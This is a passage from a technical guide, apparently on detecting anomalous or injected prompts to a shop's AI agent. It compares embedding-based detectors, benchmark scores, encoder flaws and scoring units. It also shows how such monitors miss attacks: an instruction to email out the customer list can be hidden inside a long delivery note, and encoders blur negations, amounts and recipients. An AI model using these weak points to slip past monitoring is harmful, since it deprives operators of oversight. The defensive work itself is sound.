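This method can also flag harmless prompts that belong to small groups. Breunig and colleagues suggest using at least 10 to 20 neighbours. In one of their examples, with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, all the members of the smallest group were strong outliers when k was between 10 and 35. *Text-ADBench* uses k = 30. With that setting, the shop might flag a harmless task that has only ten stored examples. Duplicates can break the calculation. If a prompt has at least k exact copies, its average reach is zero and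 its density is infinite. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues count only neighbours at different positions.

The method also takes longer to set up, because the shop has to find the neighbours of every stored prompt before it can score a new one. In very high dimensions, the time this takes is proportional to the square of the number of stored prompts, and 15,000 prompts require roughly 112 million pairwise comparisons. After that, scoring a new prompt takes little more computation than a nearest-neighbour search.

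### Mahalanobis distance

Past prompts usually vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring how far a prompt is from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction:

D(x) = √[ (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m) ]

S is the covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for each dimension of the embedding. Its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension, and the other entries are measures of how pairs of dimensions vary together. The score is based on the assumption that normal prompts form a single elliptical cloud.

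Suppose two dimensions each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A prompt 1 above average in both follows this pattern and has D = 1.03. A prompt 1 above average in one and 1 below in the other breaks the pattern and has D = 4.47, although both prompts are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. Mnemo's score, which ignores correlations, is 1 for both.

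Mahalanobis distance (D) can detect the request at 45 degrees in the two-group example. The request is farther from the origin than the mean is, in a direction in which past prompts hardly vary. If their standard deviation in that direction is 0.05, the request has a D of 5.9, while past prompts have a D of about 1. If the groups were only 40 degrees apart, though, a request halfway between them would be much closer to the mean, and its D would be only 1.2.

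In a test on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with Euclidean distance. When each embedding x has length 1, Euclidean distance from the mean m ranks prompts the same way as cosine to the mean, because |x − m|² = 1 + |m|² − 2|m| cos(x, m). The result therefore suggests that Mahalanobis distance is also much better than cosine to the mean, the simplest score.

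The same researchers' wider tests gave much weaker results. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.73, while a nearest-neighbour score reached 0.77 to 0.84. Catching 95% of the toxic texts would have meant flagging more than 95% of the safe prompts with Mahalanobis distance, and more than 80% with nearest neighbours. The safe prompts came from several sources and may not have formed a single cloud, but this probably explains little of the shortfall, because a model with eight centres and one shared covariance matrix improved the AUROC by less than 0.004 on every collection. These results suggest that the 0.944 figure is specific to one set of texts rather than typical.

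On six further collections, made up of jailbreaks and harmful requests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 and was below 0.5 on five. The harmful requests tended to lie closer to the centre of the safe prompts than the safe prompts did. This is possible because almost no points lie near the centre of high-dimensional data. Ganguly and colleagues found that 90% of 10,000 safe embeddings lay in a thin shell around their mean. A prompt well inside the shell is also unusual, but any score that simply rises with distance from the mean will make it look more normal than most safe prompts.

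#### Estimating the covariance matrix

Estimating a covariance matrix takes far more data than estimating a mean. For embeddings of 3,072 numbers, the matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries. If the shop has only 150 past prompts, they can vary in at most 149 independent directions, so the estimated variance in the other 2,923 is zero. The matrix then has no inverse, and the formula gives no score. A new prompt will nearly always differ from the mean at least slightly in one of those 2,923 directions, and dividing by a variance of zero would make its distance infinite.

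With more prompts than dimensions, the inverse exists but can still be inaccurate. Suppose embeddings follow a bell curve and the shop has 6,144 prompts, twice the number of dimensions. The squared distance of a new harmless prompt will average about twice that of the prompts used in the estimate. A threshold based on the old prompts' scores would flag far too many new ones, so the shop needs to set the threshold from the scores of past prompts it kept out of the estimate.

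Shrinkage stabilises the estimate by mixing it with a simpler matrix:

S′ = (1 − λ)S + λvI

Here v is the average variance across all dimensions, I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least λv, so the inverse exists for any λ above 0. In the example with two correlated dimensions, setting λ = 0.5 changes the squared distances of the two prompts from 1.05 and 20 to 1.38 and 3.64. The prompt that breaks the pattern is still further away, but the gap is smaller. At λ = 1 the score is Euclidean distance from the mean multiplied by a constant, which ranks prompts the same way as cosine to the mean. A shop with few past prompts needs a large λ, so it loses much of what Mahalanobis distance adds.

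Outliers in the baseline stretch the estimated ellipse, which makes new prompts that resemble them look closer to the baseline. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a software guide, describes a robust estimate that limits their influence. This estimate also needs more prompts than dimensions, so a shop with a short history would first have to reduce the number of dimensions in its embeddings. Ganguly and colleagues tried a more flexible method that uses a separate covariance matrix for the neighbourhood of each stored prompt. The ellipses became extremely elongated, the distances became unstable, and performance fell close to chance.

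### One-class support vector machines

In the one-class support vector machine that Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) introduced in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, the operator first chooses ν, the largest share of past prompts that may fall outside the fitted boundary. The score is

score = ρ − Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|²/c)

K is a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical prompts and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width c. A positive score means that the prompt is outside the boundary. To find the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ, the method represents each prompt as a point Φ(xᵢ) in a new space, in which K is the dot product. It then looks for a flat boundary that leaves most of the points on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible, by minimising

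½|w|² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w sets the direction of the boundary, and ξᵢ is how far past prompt i falls short of it. Only prompts on or outside the boundary get a weight above zero, and these are the support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that ν is also the minimum share of past prompts that are support vectors. With ν = 0.05 and 15,000 past prompts, at most 750 fall outside the boundary, and the shop has to store at least 750 support vectors.

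Whether the method works can depend on the width c. In the two-group example, each group gets half of the total weight. With c = 10, the weighted similarity is 0.91 for a past prompt and 0.94 for the request at 45 degrees, so the request looks more normal than the past prompts themselves, just as it does with the mean. With c = 0.5, the values are 0.51 and 0.31, and the request stands out. Schölkopf and colleagues left open how to choose the width, and an operator without examples of attacks cannot tell which width catches the most attacks.

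A few outliers in the baseline have limited effect on the boundary, because moving one slightly towards or away from it does not change it. Even so, scikit-learn's guide advises against training the method on data that contains outliers, and the boundary may well enclose a dense group of unwanted prompts. The method can also help clean the baseline. Schölkopf and colleagues ran it with ν at 5% on 2,007 images of handwritten digits, and most of the 20 strongest outliers were atypical or wrongly labelled. The shop could review its own strongest outliers in the same way.

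### Isolation forests

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012), in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, describe a method that does not use distances. An isolation forest consists of many random trees, each built from a small sample of past prompts. The program picks one dimension at random, cuts the sample in two at a random value, and repeats this on each part until every prompt is alone. A prompt far from the others usually needs fewer cuts. If h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x, and each tree uses s prompts, then

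score = 2^(−h(x)/A(s)), where A(s) = 2H(s − 1) − 2(s − 1)/s

H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, and A(s) is the average number of cuts a prompt needs in a random tree of s points. Weka's *IsolationForest*, a widely available implementation, uses 100 trees of 256 points by default, which makes A(s) about 10.2. A prompt that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many scores 0.71.

Small samples keep the method fast and leave fewer prompts from any unwanted group in each tree. If 150 of the shop's 15,000 stored prompts are copies of one attack, a tree built from 256 prompts contains two or three of them on average. But a harmless task with 15 stored examples is missing from about 77% of the trees, so it may look just as isolated as an attack.

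Isolation forests may suit embeddings poorly, mainly because each cut uses a single dimension, whereas an embedding spreads meaning over many. Rotating all the embeddings together would leave every cosine similarity unchanged but produce different trees. Pelletier (2024) proved in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that the method effectively finds geometrically isolated points in a sample, but described its statistical properties as little understood. The proof doesn't establish whether attacks on agents will produce such points.

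### Cost and measured performance

The table estimates the cost of each score for a baseline of 15,000 prompts with embeddings of 3,072 numbers.

| Score | Assumption about normal prompts | Numbers to store | Work per new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to the mean | They form one compact group | 3,072 | About 3,000 multiplications |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Each has at least k close precedents | 46 million | 46 million multiplications |
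| Local outlier factor | Each is about as crowded as its neighbours | Slightly over 46 million | Slightly over 46 million multiplications |
| Mahalanobis distance | They form one elliptical cloud | 9.4 million | 9.4 million multiplications |
| One-class support vector machine, ν = 0.05 | They lie within a smooth boundary | At least 2.3 million | At least 2.3 million multiplications |
| Isolation forest, 100 trees of 256 | They take many random cuts to isolate | About 50,000 | About 1,000 comparisons |

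None of these computations takes long for a shop with 15,000 prompts, since 46 million multiplications take a fraction of a second. Nearest-neighbour searches require a lot of computation with many millions of prompts, so operators usually turn to approximate searches, which may miss the closest match.

More elaborate detectors train a neural network on the embeddings. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal embeddings, and scores new ones by their reconstruction error. Deep SVDD learns to map normal embeddings into a small sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. DPAD learns to project embeddings into fewer dimensions, where normal texts lie close together, and then applies a nearest-neighbour score. The August 2026 revision of *Text-ADBench* compared these three with seven simpler detectors on 12 collections of text, using 33 kinds of embedding. The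 table gives average AUROC for seven of the ten detectors.

| Detector | Type | With the best embedding for each collection | Averaged over all embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-th nearest neighbour | Simple | 0.907 | 0.777 |
| One-class support vector machine | Simple | 0.897 | 0.747 |
| Autoencoder | Deep | 0.895 | 0.789 |
| Local outlier factor | Simple | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| DPAD | Deep | 0.873 | 0.751 |
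| Deep SVDD | Deep | 0.850 | 0.701 |
| Isolation forest | Simple | 0.805 | 0.680 |

The benchmark concludes that deep detectors have no advantage based on results with the best embedding for each collection, where nearest neighbours did better than the autoencoder by 0.013. The shop can't choose embeddings this way because it has no labelled anomalies. Averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder did better by 0.011. It also did better in a smaller comparison with 1,000 normal texts for training, by 0.019 with one embedding model and 0.022 with another. These results suggest that a neural network adds little, and the other two deep detectors did worse than nearest neighbours both with the best embeddings and on average.

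Results vary more between collections than the averages show. One collection treated emails from two Enron accounts as normal and emails from accounts with a single message as anomalies, which is fairly close to spotting an unfamiliar sender. With the best embeddings, the one-class support vector machine scored 0.992 and nearest neighbours scored 0.928. On abstracts of scientific papers, with psychology as the normal subject, nearest neighbours scored higher, at 0.809 against 0.691 for the support vector machine.

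The isolation forest and ECOD, another detector that examines each dimension separately, had the two lowest averages in both columns. This supports the doubt about judging embeddings one dimension at a time. The benchmark did not include cosine to the mean or Mahalanobis distance, and its anomalies were mostly texts on other subjects or from other sources, so the ranking might change on attacks against agents.

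For the shop, a nearest-neighbour score on a deduplicated baseline is a reasonable starting point, because it works with several tasks and needs no training. Changing the detector would probably matter less than changing the embeddings. The gap between the best embeddings and the average ones is 0.13 for nearest neighbours, about ten times the gap between nearest neighbours and the autoencoder in either column.

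## Choosing an embedding model

Every detector in the previous section assumes that prompts with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. How well this holds depends on the embedding model. The average cosine between unrelated texts is 0.02 for one widely used model and 0.70 for another. Many models also place a sentence very close to its negation. A high cosine therefore indicates similar meaning only if it is high for that model and the model's embeddings separate prompts that differ in ways the shop cares about.

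### Anisotropy

Suppose a model gives a past question about a parcel the embedding (1, 0, 0) and a new joke about penguins the embedding (0, 1, 0). Their cosine is 0. If the model then adds the same vector, (0, 0, 2), to every embedding, the two become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine rises to 4/5 = 0.8, although the texts are as unrelated as before. If the shop lets through any prompt with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a past prompt, it now lets the joke through.

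Researchers call this crowding of embeddings into a few directions anisotropy. Because of it, a threshold such as 0.8 is meaningful only for a specific model.

A shared vector compresses the scale but can leave the ranking alone. If it has length c and is at right angles to the original embeddings, which have length 1, then

new cosine = (old cosine + c²)/(1 + c²)

With c = 2, old cosines of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The shop only has to raise its threshold.

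Uneven variation does more damage because it can make unrelated prompts look more similar than related ones. Suppose the third number in an embedding swings between 5 and −5 depending on punctuation. Two parcel questions might then have the embeddings (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5), with a cosine of −0.92, while the first question and a joke at (0, 1, 5) have a cosine of 0.96. No cosine threshold could flag the joke as unlike the first question without also flagging the second question. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found a similar problem in the word vectors of several language models. A few "rogue dimensions", which correlated strongly with punctuation and word position, dominated the cosines. In the last layer of one model, XLNet, removing one of the 768 dimensions changed the cosines so much that the new ones explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones.

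*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition, in which embeddings are isotropic only when they vary equally in all directions. By that definition, the average cosine of random pairs doesn't measure isotropy. It mostly reflects the mean embedding, and subtracting the mean brings the average cosine close to 0 no matter how unevenly the embeddings vary.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured both properties for 19 encoders. The table shows seven of them.

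| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.003 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.002 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.005 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 0.015 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 0.026 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.411 |

E5-large resembles the example with the shared vector. Its cosines are high, but they can still rank texts well because its variance is well spread. GPT-2 has both high cosines and poorly spread variance.

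### A test for crowded encoders

Parupudi tested when other simple similarity measures beat cosine. The experiment covered 19 measures, including Euclidean distance, and seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or whether one sentence implies the other. For each combination, Parupudi calculated the rank correlation between the measured similarities and the labels.

The results depended on the share of variance in the largest dimension, shown in the table's last column. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if this share exceeded 0.01. On average, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 on the nine crowded encoders, but by only 0.001 on the ten well-spread ones. A single measure that uses only the order of the numbers in each embedding achieved 0.053 of the gain on crowded encoders. It turns (0.2, 9, −0.1) into the ranks (2, 3, 1), so the 9 has no more influence than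 0.3 would have.

The share also predicted the size of the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. An encoder's training was a less reliable guide. E5-Mistral-7B was trained for cosine comparison but has crowded embeddings, whereas the embeddings of multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model, are well spread, and both models behaved as their variance predicted.

To test whether the dominant directions caused the problem, Parupudi removed the ten directions in which each encoder's embeddings varied most. On the crowded encoders, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, which suggests those directions carried useful information. These results are strong evidence that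 the dominant directions caused the problem, but not proof, because removing a direction also removes whatever else it encodes.

For the shop, the encoder matters more than the similarity measure. Even with the best alternative to cosine, the crowded encoders scored far below the 0.602 that the well-spread encoders averaged with cosine. The experiment used short, mostly English texts and didn't test anomaly detection, but a detector relies on the same comparisons.

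The cutoff of 0.01 is rough, because no encoder in the study had a share between 0.005 and 0.015 and any cutoff in that gap would have produced the same groups. The share under a perfectly even spread also depends on the number of dimensions. It is 0.0026 for 384 dimensions and 0.00024 for 4,096. The shop should also calculate the share on varied texts, as Parupudi did. If half its own prompts concern parcels and half concern invoices, much of their variance may come from the difference between the two tasks, which is information the detector needs.

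### Mean subtraction and whitening

An operator can also change the embeddings after the model produces them. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) estimated the mean embedding of each of 38 models from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The length of this mean ranged from 0.19 to 0.86 across the models. When embeddings have length 1, the average cosine similarity of random pairs is the square of the mean's length, so these lengths correspond to average cosines from 0.04 to 0.74.

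They tested two corrections. One subtracts the mean from each embedding e, and the other removes only the part of e that points in the mean's direction, u = μ/|μ|:

subtraction: e′ = (e − μ)/|e − μ|

projection: e′ = (e − (e·u)u)/|e − (e·u)u|

In the penguin example, both methods remove the shared (0, 0, 2) and return the cosine to 0. Projection is less sensitive to error in the estimated length of μ because it uses only its direction. It clearly improved classification on 29 of the 38 models and clearly harmed none, but the gains were small. In a closer comparison of five models, it changed the average task score by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points. Ren and colleagues had also deliberately added models with long mean vectors, the kind that benefit most.

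Whitening goes further. It subtracts the mean and rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction:

e′ = S^(−1/2)(e − μ), rescaled to length 1

S is the covariance matrix from the previous section. Full whitening lowered the scores of all five models by 0.64 to 5.18 points, probably because it magnifies directions in which embeddings hardly vary, and much of the variation there may be noise. Before the rescaling to length 1, the whitened vector's length equals the Mahalanobis distance, so a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance already includes whitening. Timkey and van Schijndel used a milder correction called standardisation, which rescales each dimension separately, as Mnemo's score does.

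If the shop subtracts the mean of its own baseline from its embeddings, it removes what parcel questions have in common, which is what distinguishes them from other texts. The baseline's new mean is also zero, so cosine similarity to it is undefined. Subtracting a mean estimated from general text avoids both problems.

Rescaling embeddings to length 1 after subtracting the mean can also mislead. Two embeddings that differ from the mean by (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are almost identical, but after subtraction and rescaling their cosine similarity is 0. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that this combination can reverse a real difference between groups of texts.

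### Arbitrary cosines in linear models

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a deeper objection. It studies simple recommendation models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose one item is (1, 1), another is (1, −1), and a user is (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first number of every item by 3 and dividing the first number of every user by 3 changes the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. If the training loss depends only on the predictions, it is the same for both versions.

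Steck and colleagues show that a common training method has this freedom because it penalises large numbers in the product of the two sets of vectors, which rescaling doesn't change. In one version of the model, an allowed rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. A related method penalises each set separately, and its solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines.

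The proof covers only these linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. They list training on cosine as a remedy, and developers of text encoders commonly do this with the contrastive method described earlier. With such training, stretching one dimension would change the cosines and therefore the quantity that training minimises. The objection is more serious for vectors taken straight from an ordinary language model, which nobody trained for cosine comparison.

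Contrastive training only loosely constrains the overall level of the cosines. Adding the same constant to every cosine multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction in the contrastive loss by the same factor, so the fraction doesn't change. The loss depends on differences between cosines, which helps explain why the average cosine between unrelated texts can be 0.02 for one good encoder and 0.70 for another.

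### Models and pooling compared

Language models produce one vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Pooling turns these vectors into a single embedding, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last one. The 33 embeddings in *Text-ADBench* come from different models and pooling methods. The table shows nine of these embeddings, with AUROC averaged over all ten detectors.

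| Embedding | Spam text messages | Enron emails | All 12 collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average | 0.403 | 0.652 | 0.661 |
| Llama 2 without contrastive training, last token | 0.622 | 0.577 | 0.607 |
| Llama 2 with supervised contrastive training, last token | 0.914 | 0.827 | 0.808 |
| The same Llama 2 model, average | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.780 |
| Llama 3 with supervised contrastive training, last token | 0.907 | 0.800 | 0.792 |
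| The same Llama 3 model, average | 0.866 | 0.799 | 0.808 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.775 | 0.781 | 0.779 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.579 | 0.741 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.654 | 0.776 | 0.777 |

Contrastive training made a large difference. Without it, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than GloVe's fixed word vectors. OpenAI's two newer models did worse than the older ada-002 on spam, and neither beat it on average. Five of the 12 collections come from the same set of Wikipedia entries, so models that separate encyclopaedia topics well have an advantage in the last column.

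The benchmark's recommendation in most cases is the last token, but the best pooling method varies. With one version of Mistral, the last token scored 0.64 on scientific abstracts and averaging scored 0.40. With one version of Llama 3 on a collection of Wikipedia entries, the last token scored 0.75 and averaging scored 0.95. Pooling can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, so an operator who takes vectors from a language model should test both methods.

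Testing every combination of embedding and detector takes time, so the benchmark includes a method for predicting some results from others. The results for each collection form a table of 33 embeddings by ten detectors. The method assigns one number to each embedding and one to each detector, chosen so that their products match the known results as closely as possible. These products fill in the missing results. The average error ranged from 2.5% to 7.0% across the collections with half the table missing, and from 5.4% to 15.3% with 70% missing. For one collection of newsgroup posts, the prediction took under two seconds, while running the tests took 85 minutes.

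This may be accurate enough to discard weak candidates, but a 5% error on an AUROC of 0.80 is 0.04, which is more than the difference between many of the better embeddings. The regularity is also less surprising than it looks, because the formula would fit perfectly if every result in the table were 0.80. The shop still needs labelled anomalies to obtain the known results.

### Differences that encoders blur or exaggerate

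The detector misses unusual prompts if the encoder gives them nearly the same embeddings as ordinary ones, and it raises false alarms if the encoder exaggerates harmless differences. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show both kinds of error.

#### Negation

"Apply the returns policy" and "Do not apply the returns policy" are likely to get similar anomaly scores, because embedding models often place a sentence close to its negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), eight of nine encoders placed "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth gave both a cosine similarity of 0.95. Across a larger collection, every encoder tested gave sentences and their negations cosine similarities between 0.6 and 1. Even when people had rated another sentence almost equivalent to the original, the encoders placed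 it closer to the original than the negation only 77% of the time.

The embedding still contains some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text encoders from models that match images with captions, and subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X". The difference was about 31% as long as an embedding and pointed in a fairly consistent direction across concepts (average cosine 0.62), but ordinary similarity scores reflected it poorly.

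Cao's repair gives more weight to the dimensions that separate paraphrases from negations. It calculates vₖ, the average amount by which dimension k makes paraphrases look more similar than negations, and weights that dimension in proportion to exp(avₖ), where a controls the strength of the correction. This significantly improved the encoders' handling of negation without retraining them. Cao recommends keeping the original embeddings for tasks that depend on topic, so the shop would need to run the weighted comparison as a separate check. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes encoders on sets of three sentences generated with a large language model.

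#### Amounts and recipients

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested thirteen encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the encoder should place the question closer to an answer that mentions 20% than to one that mentions 5%. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The task requires an encoder to apply a condition such as "over 15%", so it doesn't show how far an embedding moves when an amount changes.

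*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) compared phrases such as "2.5 meters" and "3 meters" in 24 encoders. Cosine similarity correctly identified which of two quantities was nearer to a third 68% of the time on average, and 75% with the best encoder. Two popular encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the spellings were more alike. Reweighting the embedding dimensions raised the average rank correlation with true distance on new examples only from 0.33 to 0.36.

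A refund request for £2,000 may therefore look much like one for £20. The agent's tools can handle this better than the embedding can, for instance by requiring staff approval for any refund above £200.

The closest evidence on changed recipients concerns word order. PAWS, one of Parupudi's collections, contains pairs of sentences made by scrambling words, which can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning. "Send Anna's refund to Ben" and "Send Ben's refund to Anna" would be such a pair. On the well-spread encoders, cosine's rank correlation with the right answers was 0.24 on PAWS, compared with 0.59 on ordinary pairs of questions. These results don't show what happens when somebody replaces one email address with another, but the shop can measure that on its own prompts. It can also limit which addresses the agent may write to.

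#### Length

Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to lengths from 10 to 150 words. With the encoder BGE, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, although the authors and topics were the same. With mpnet, another encoder trained for sentence similarity, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Longer comments were also closer to the overall mean in BGE. If the shop used BGE with cosine to the mean, a long prompt could look more normal than a short one just because of its length, even if long texts were not cut off or averaged.

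The cause of this crowding is less clear. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that it comes from pooling and changes of subject within a text, rather than from length itself. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong correlation between length and any single dimension of one encoder's embeddings. This is reassuring about that encoder, but weak correlations in many dimensions could still add up.

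Subtracting the mean only partly fixes the problem. When Liu and Shu did this with DeBERTa, a language model not trained for sentence similarity, the average cosine still varied with text length. It was 0.34 at 10 words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150. They recommend comparing texts of similar length instead. The shop could sort its past prompts into a few length bands and check whether harmless prompts in different bands get similar scores.

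#### Language and format

If a customer writes in French to ask about a parcel, the embedding may reflect the change of language as well as the question. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared 58 languages in multilingual BERT and found that the similarities between their embeddings reflected language families. Newer dedicated sentence encoders may do better, since multilingual BERT isn't one. Ren and colleagues found that the mean embedding of one such encoder hardly changed between English and a mixture of ten languages (the cosine between the two means was 0.97). The same mean correction may therefore work across languages, but the result doesn't show that translations of the same prompt have similar embeddings.

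Small changes in format also matter. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 12 percentage points depending on how they wrote the numbers, and that encoders treated 8% and 0.08 differently. In Opitz and Michail's tests, encoders barely captured the equivalence between a number in words and the same number in digits. Changing a web form's output from "2 items" to "two items" could therefore raise the scores of harmless prompts.

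Some encoders also expect an instruction before the text, such as a request to classify it. Ren and colleagues found that, for one of these encoders, a classification instruction turned the mean embedding by about 30 degrees, while a search instruction turned it by only 8. Past and new prompts therefore need the same instruction, or the comparison will partly measure the difference between instructions.

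### Testing candidates on the agent's own prompts

Public benchmarks can produce a shortlist, but they don't contain the shop's customers, products or forms. The shop can compare three or four candidates as follows:

1. Embed several hundred varied texts that have nothing to do with the shop. Record the average cosine of random pairs and the share of variance in the largest dimension. A high average means only that the threshold must allow for it, while a high share is a reason to choose another model or remove dominant directions.
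2. Hold back a few hundred ordinary prompts and build a baseline from the rest. Score the held-back prompts alongside prompts meant for other agents, and calculate the AUROC with the detector the shop intends to use. This tests whether the model separates the shop's work from other subjects, not whether it catches attacks.
3. Take 200 ordinary prompts and write two versions of each, one with the same meaning and one with a negation, a new amount or a new recipient. Count how often the version with the changed meaning is farther from the original, and keep the counts for each kind of change separate.
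4. Lengthen, translate and reformat another set of harmless prompts, and record how much their anomaly scores rise.

All candidate models should embed the same texts, since a loosely worded paraphrase makes any model look worse at spotting changes in meaning. Small differences between models will mostly be due to chance. With 200 prompts, a result near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and splitting the prompts among three kinds of change makes the result for each kind less certain.

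The best model in the second test may do badly in the third. The second test matters more to a shop that is mainly concerned about requests unrelated to its business. A shop that is mainly concerned about dishonest refund requests has reason to put more effort into rules for the agent's tools if every candidate model does badly in the third test.

### Changing the model version

Embeddings from different models, or different versions of one model, are not comparable. Suppose a new version rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, moving a prompt from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The cosine between any two new embeddings is the same as it was between the old ones, but the cosine between the old and new embeddings of the same prompt is 0, so the shop would flag an exact copy of a past prompt.

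The software may not report an error when it compares embeddings from different models. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small both produce 1,536 numbers, so a program can compute a cosine between their embeddings, even though the result is meaningless. Whenever the model version changes, the shop therefore has to embed its whole baseline again with the new model, recalculate any averages, covariance matrices and mean corrections, and choose a new threshold.

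An old threshold can be badly wrong even after the shop has re-embedded everything. Ren and colleagues found that the mean embedding had a length of 0.82 for the encoder bge-base-en and 0.59 for its successor, bge-base-en-v1.5. Squaring these lengths gives average cosine similarities of 0.67 and 0.35 for random pairs of texts, or average cosine distances of 0.33 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.3 that suited the old version might flag many ordinary prompts in the new one, because they are likely to be farther apart too.

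Re-embedding requires the original texts. A shop that has deleted its customers' messages and kept only embeddings or averages has to collect new prompts to rebuild its baseline. If it still has the messages, re-embedding a baseline of 15,000 prompts takes little compute, and the shop can run the old and new detectors side by side until it has set the new detector's threshold.

To catch unannounced changes by a commercial provider, the shop can embed the same 20 test sentences every day and compare the new embeddings with the stored originals. Each cosine similarity should be almost exactly 1. If several are noticeably lower, the shop should stop relying on the scores until it finds out what changed.

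## Scoring requests, segments, replies and sessions

So far the shop's detector has turned each prompt into one embedding. The shop could choose a different unit of comparison, which is the stretch of text or activity that gets one anomaly score. The same event can look normal under one unit and unusual under another.

Suppose a courier's 400-word delivery note contains a 20-word sentence telling the agent to email out the customer list. The whole note resembles hundreds of past notes, but no sentence in those notes resembles this one. Conversely, "The second one, please" is unlike most messages that open a conversation, but it is an ordinary answer after the agent offers two delivery dates.

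| Unit | What stands out | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | A request unrelated to the shop | One odd sentence in a long delivery note |
| Segment, such as a sentence | That odd sentence | An odd request made up of ordinary sentences |
| Prompt and reply together | A parcel question answered with somebody else's invoice | A harmful tool call behind an ordinary reply |
| Session | An unusual order of ordinary requests | One odd step in a long session, if the shop averages the steps |

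The baseline has to use the same unit as the new text. If the shop compares single sentences with whole messages, the scores partly measure the difference in length.

### Dilution in long texts

In the simplest model of an encoder, a text's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its parts. If a share p of the text points in a direction at right angles to the rest, then

cosine with the normal direction = (1 − p)/√[(1 − p)² + p²]

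For the delivery note, p is 0.05 and the cosine is 0.9986, so the anomaly score is 0.0014. The same sentence sent on its own would score 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would flag the note only if at least slightly more than half of it were unrelated text.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* proves a general result for this model. If a text has k sentences with an average cosine distance D between pairs, the average distance from the text's embedding to its sentences is

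1 − √[1 − D(k − 1)/k]

For ten sentences, this distance is 0.2 when D is 0.4, and 0.68 when all the sentence embeddings are at right angles to each other. The more varied a text is, the less its embedding resembles those of its individual sentences. Real encoders follow this pattern approximately: in a test that encoded groups of ten sentences from scientific papers as single texts, the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88.

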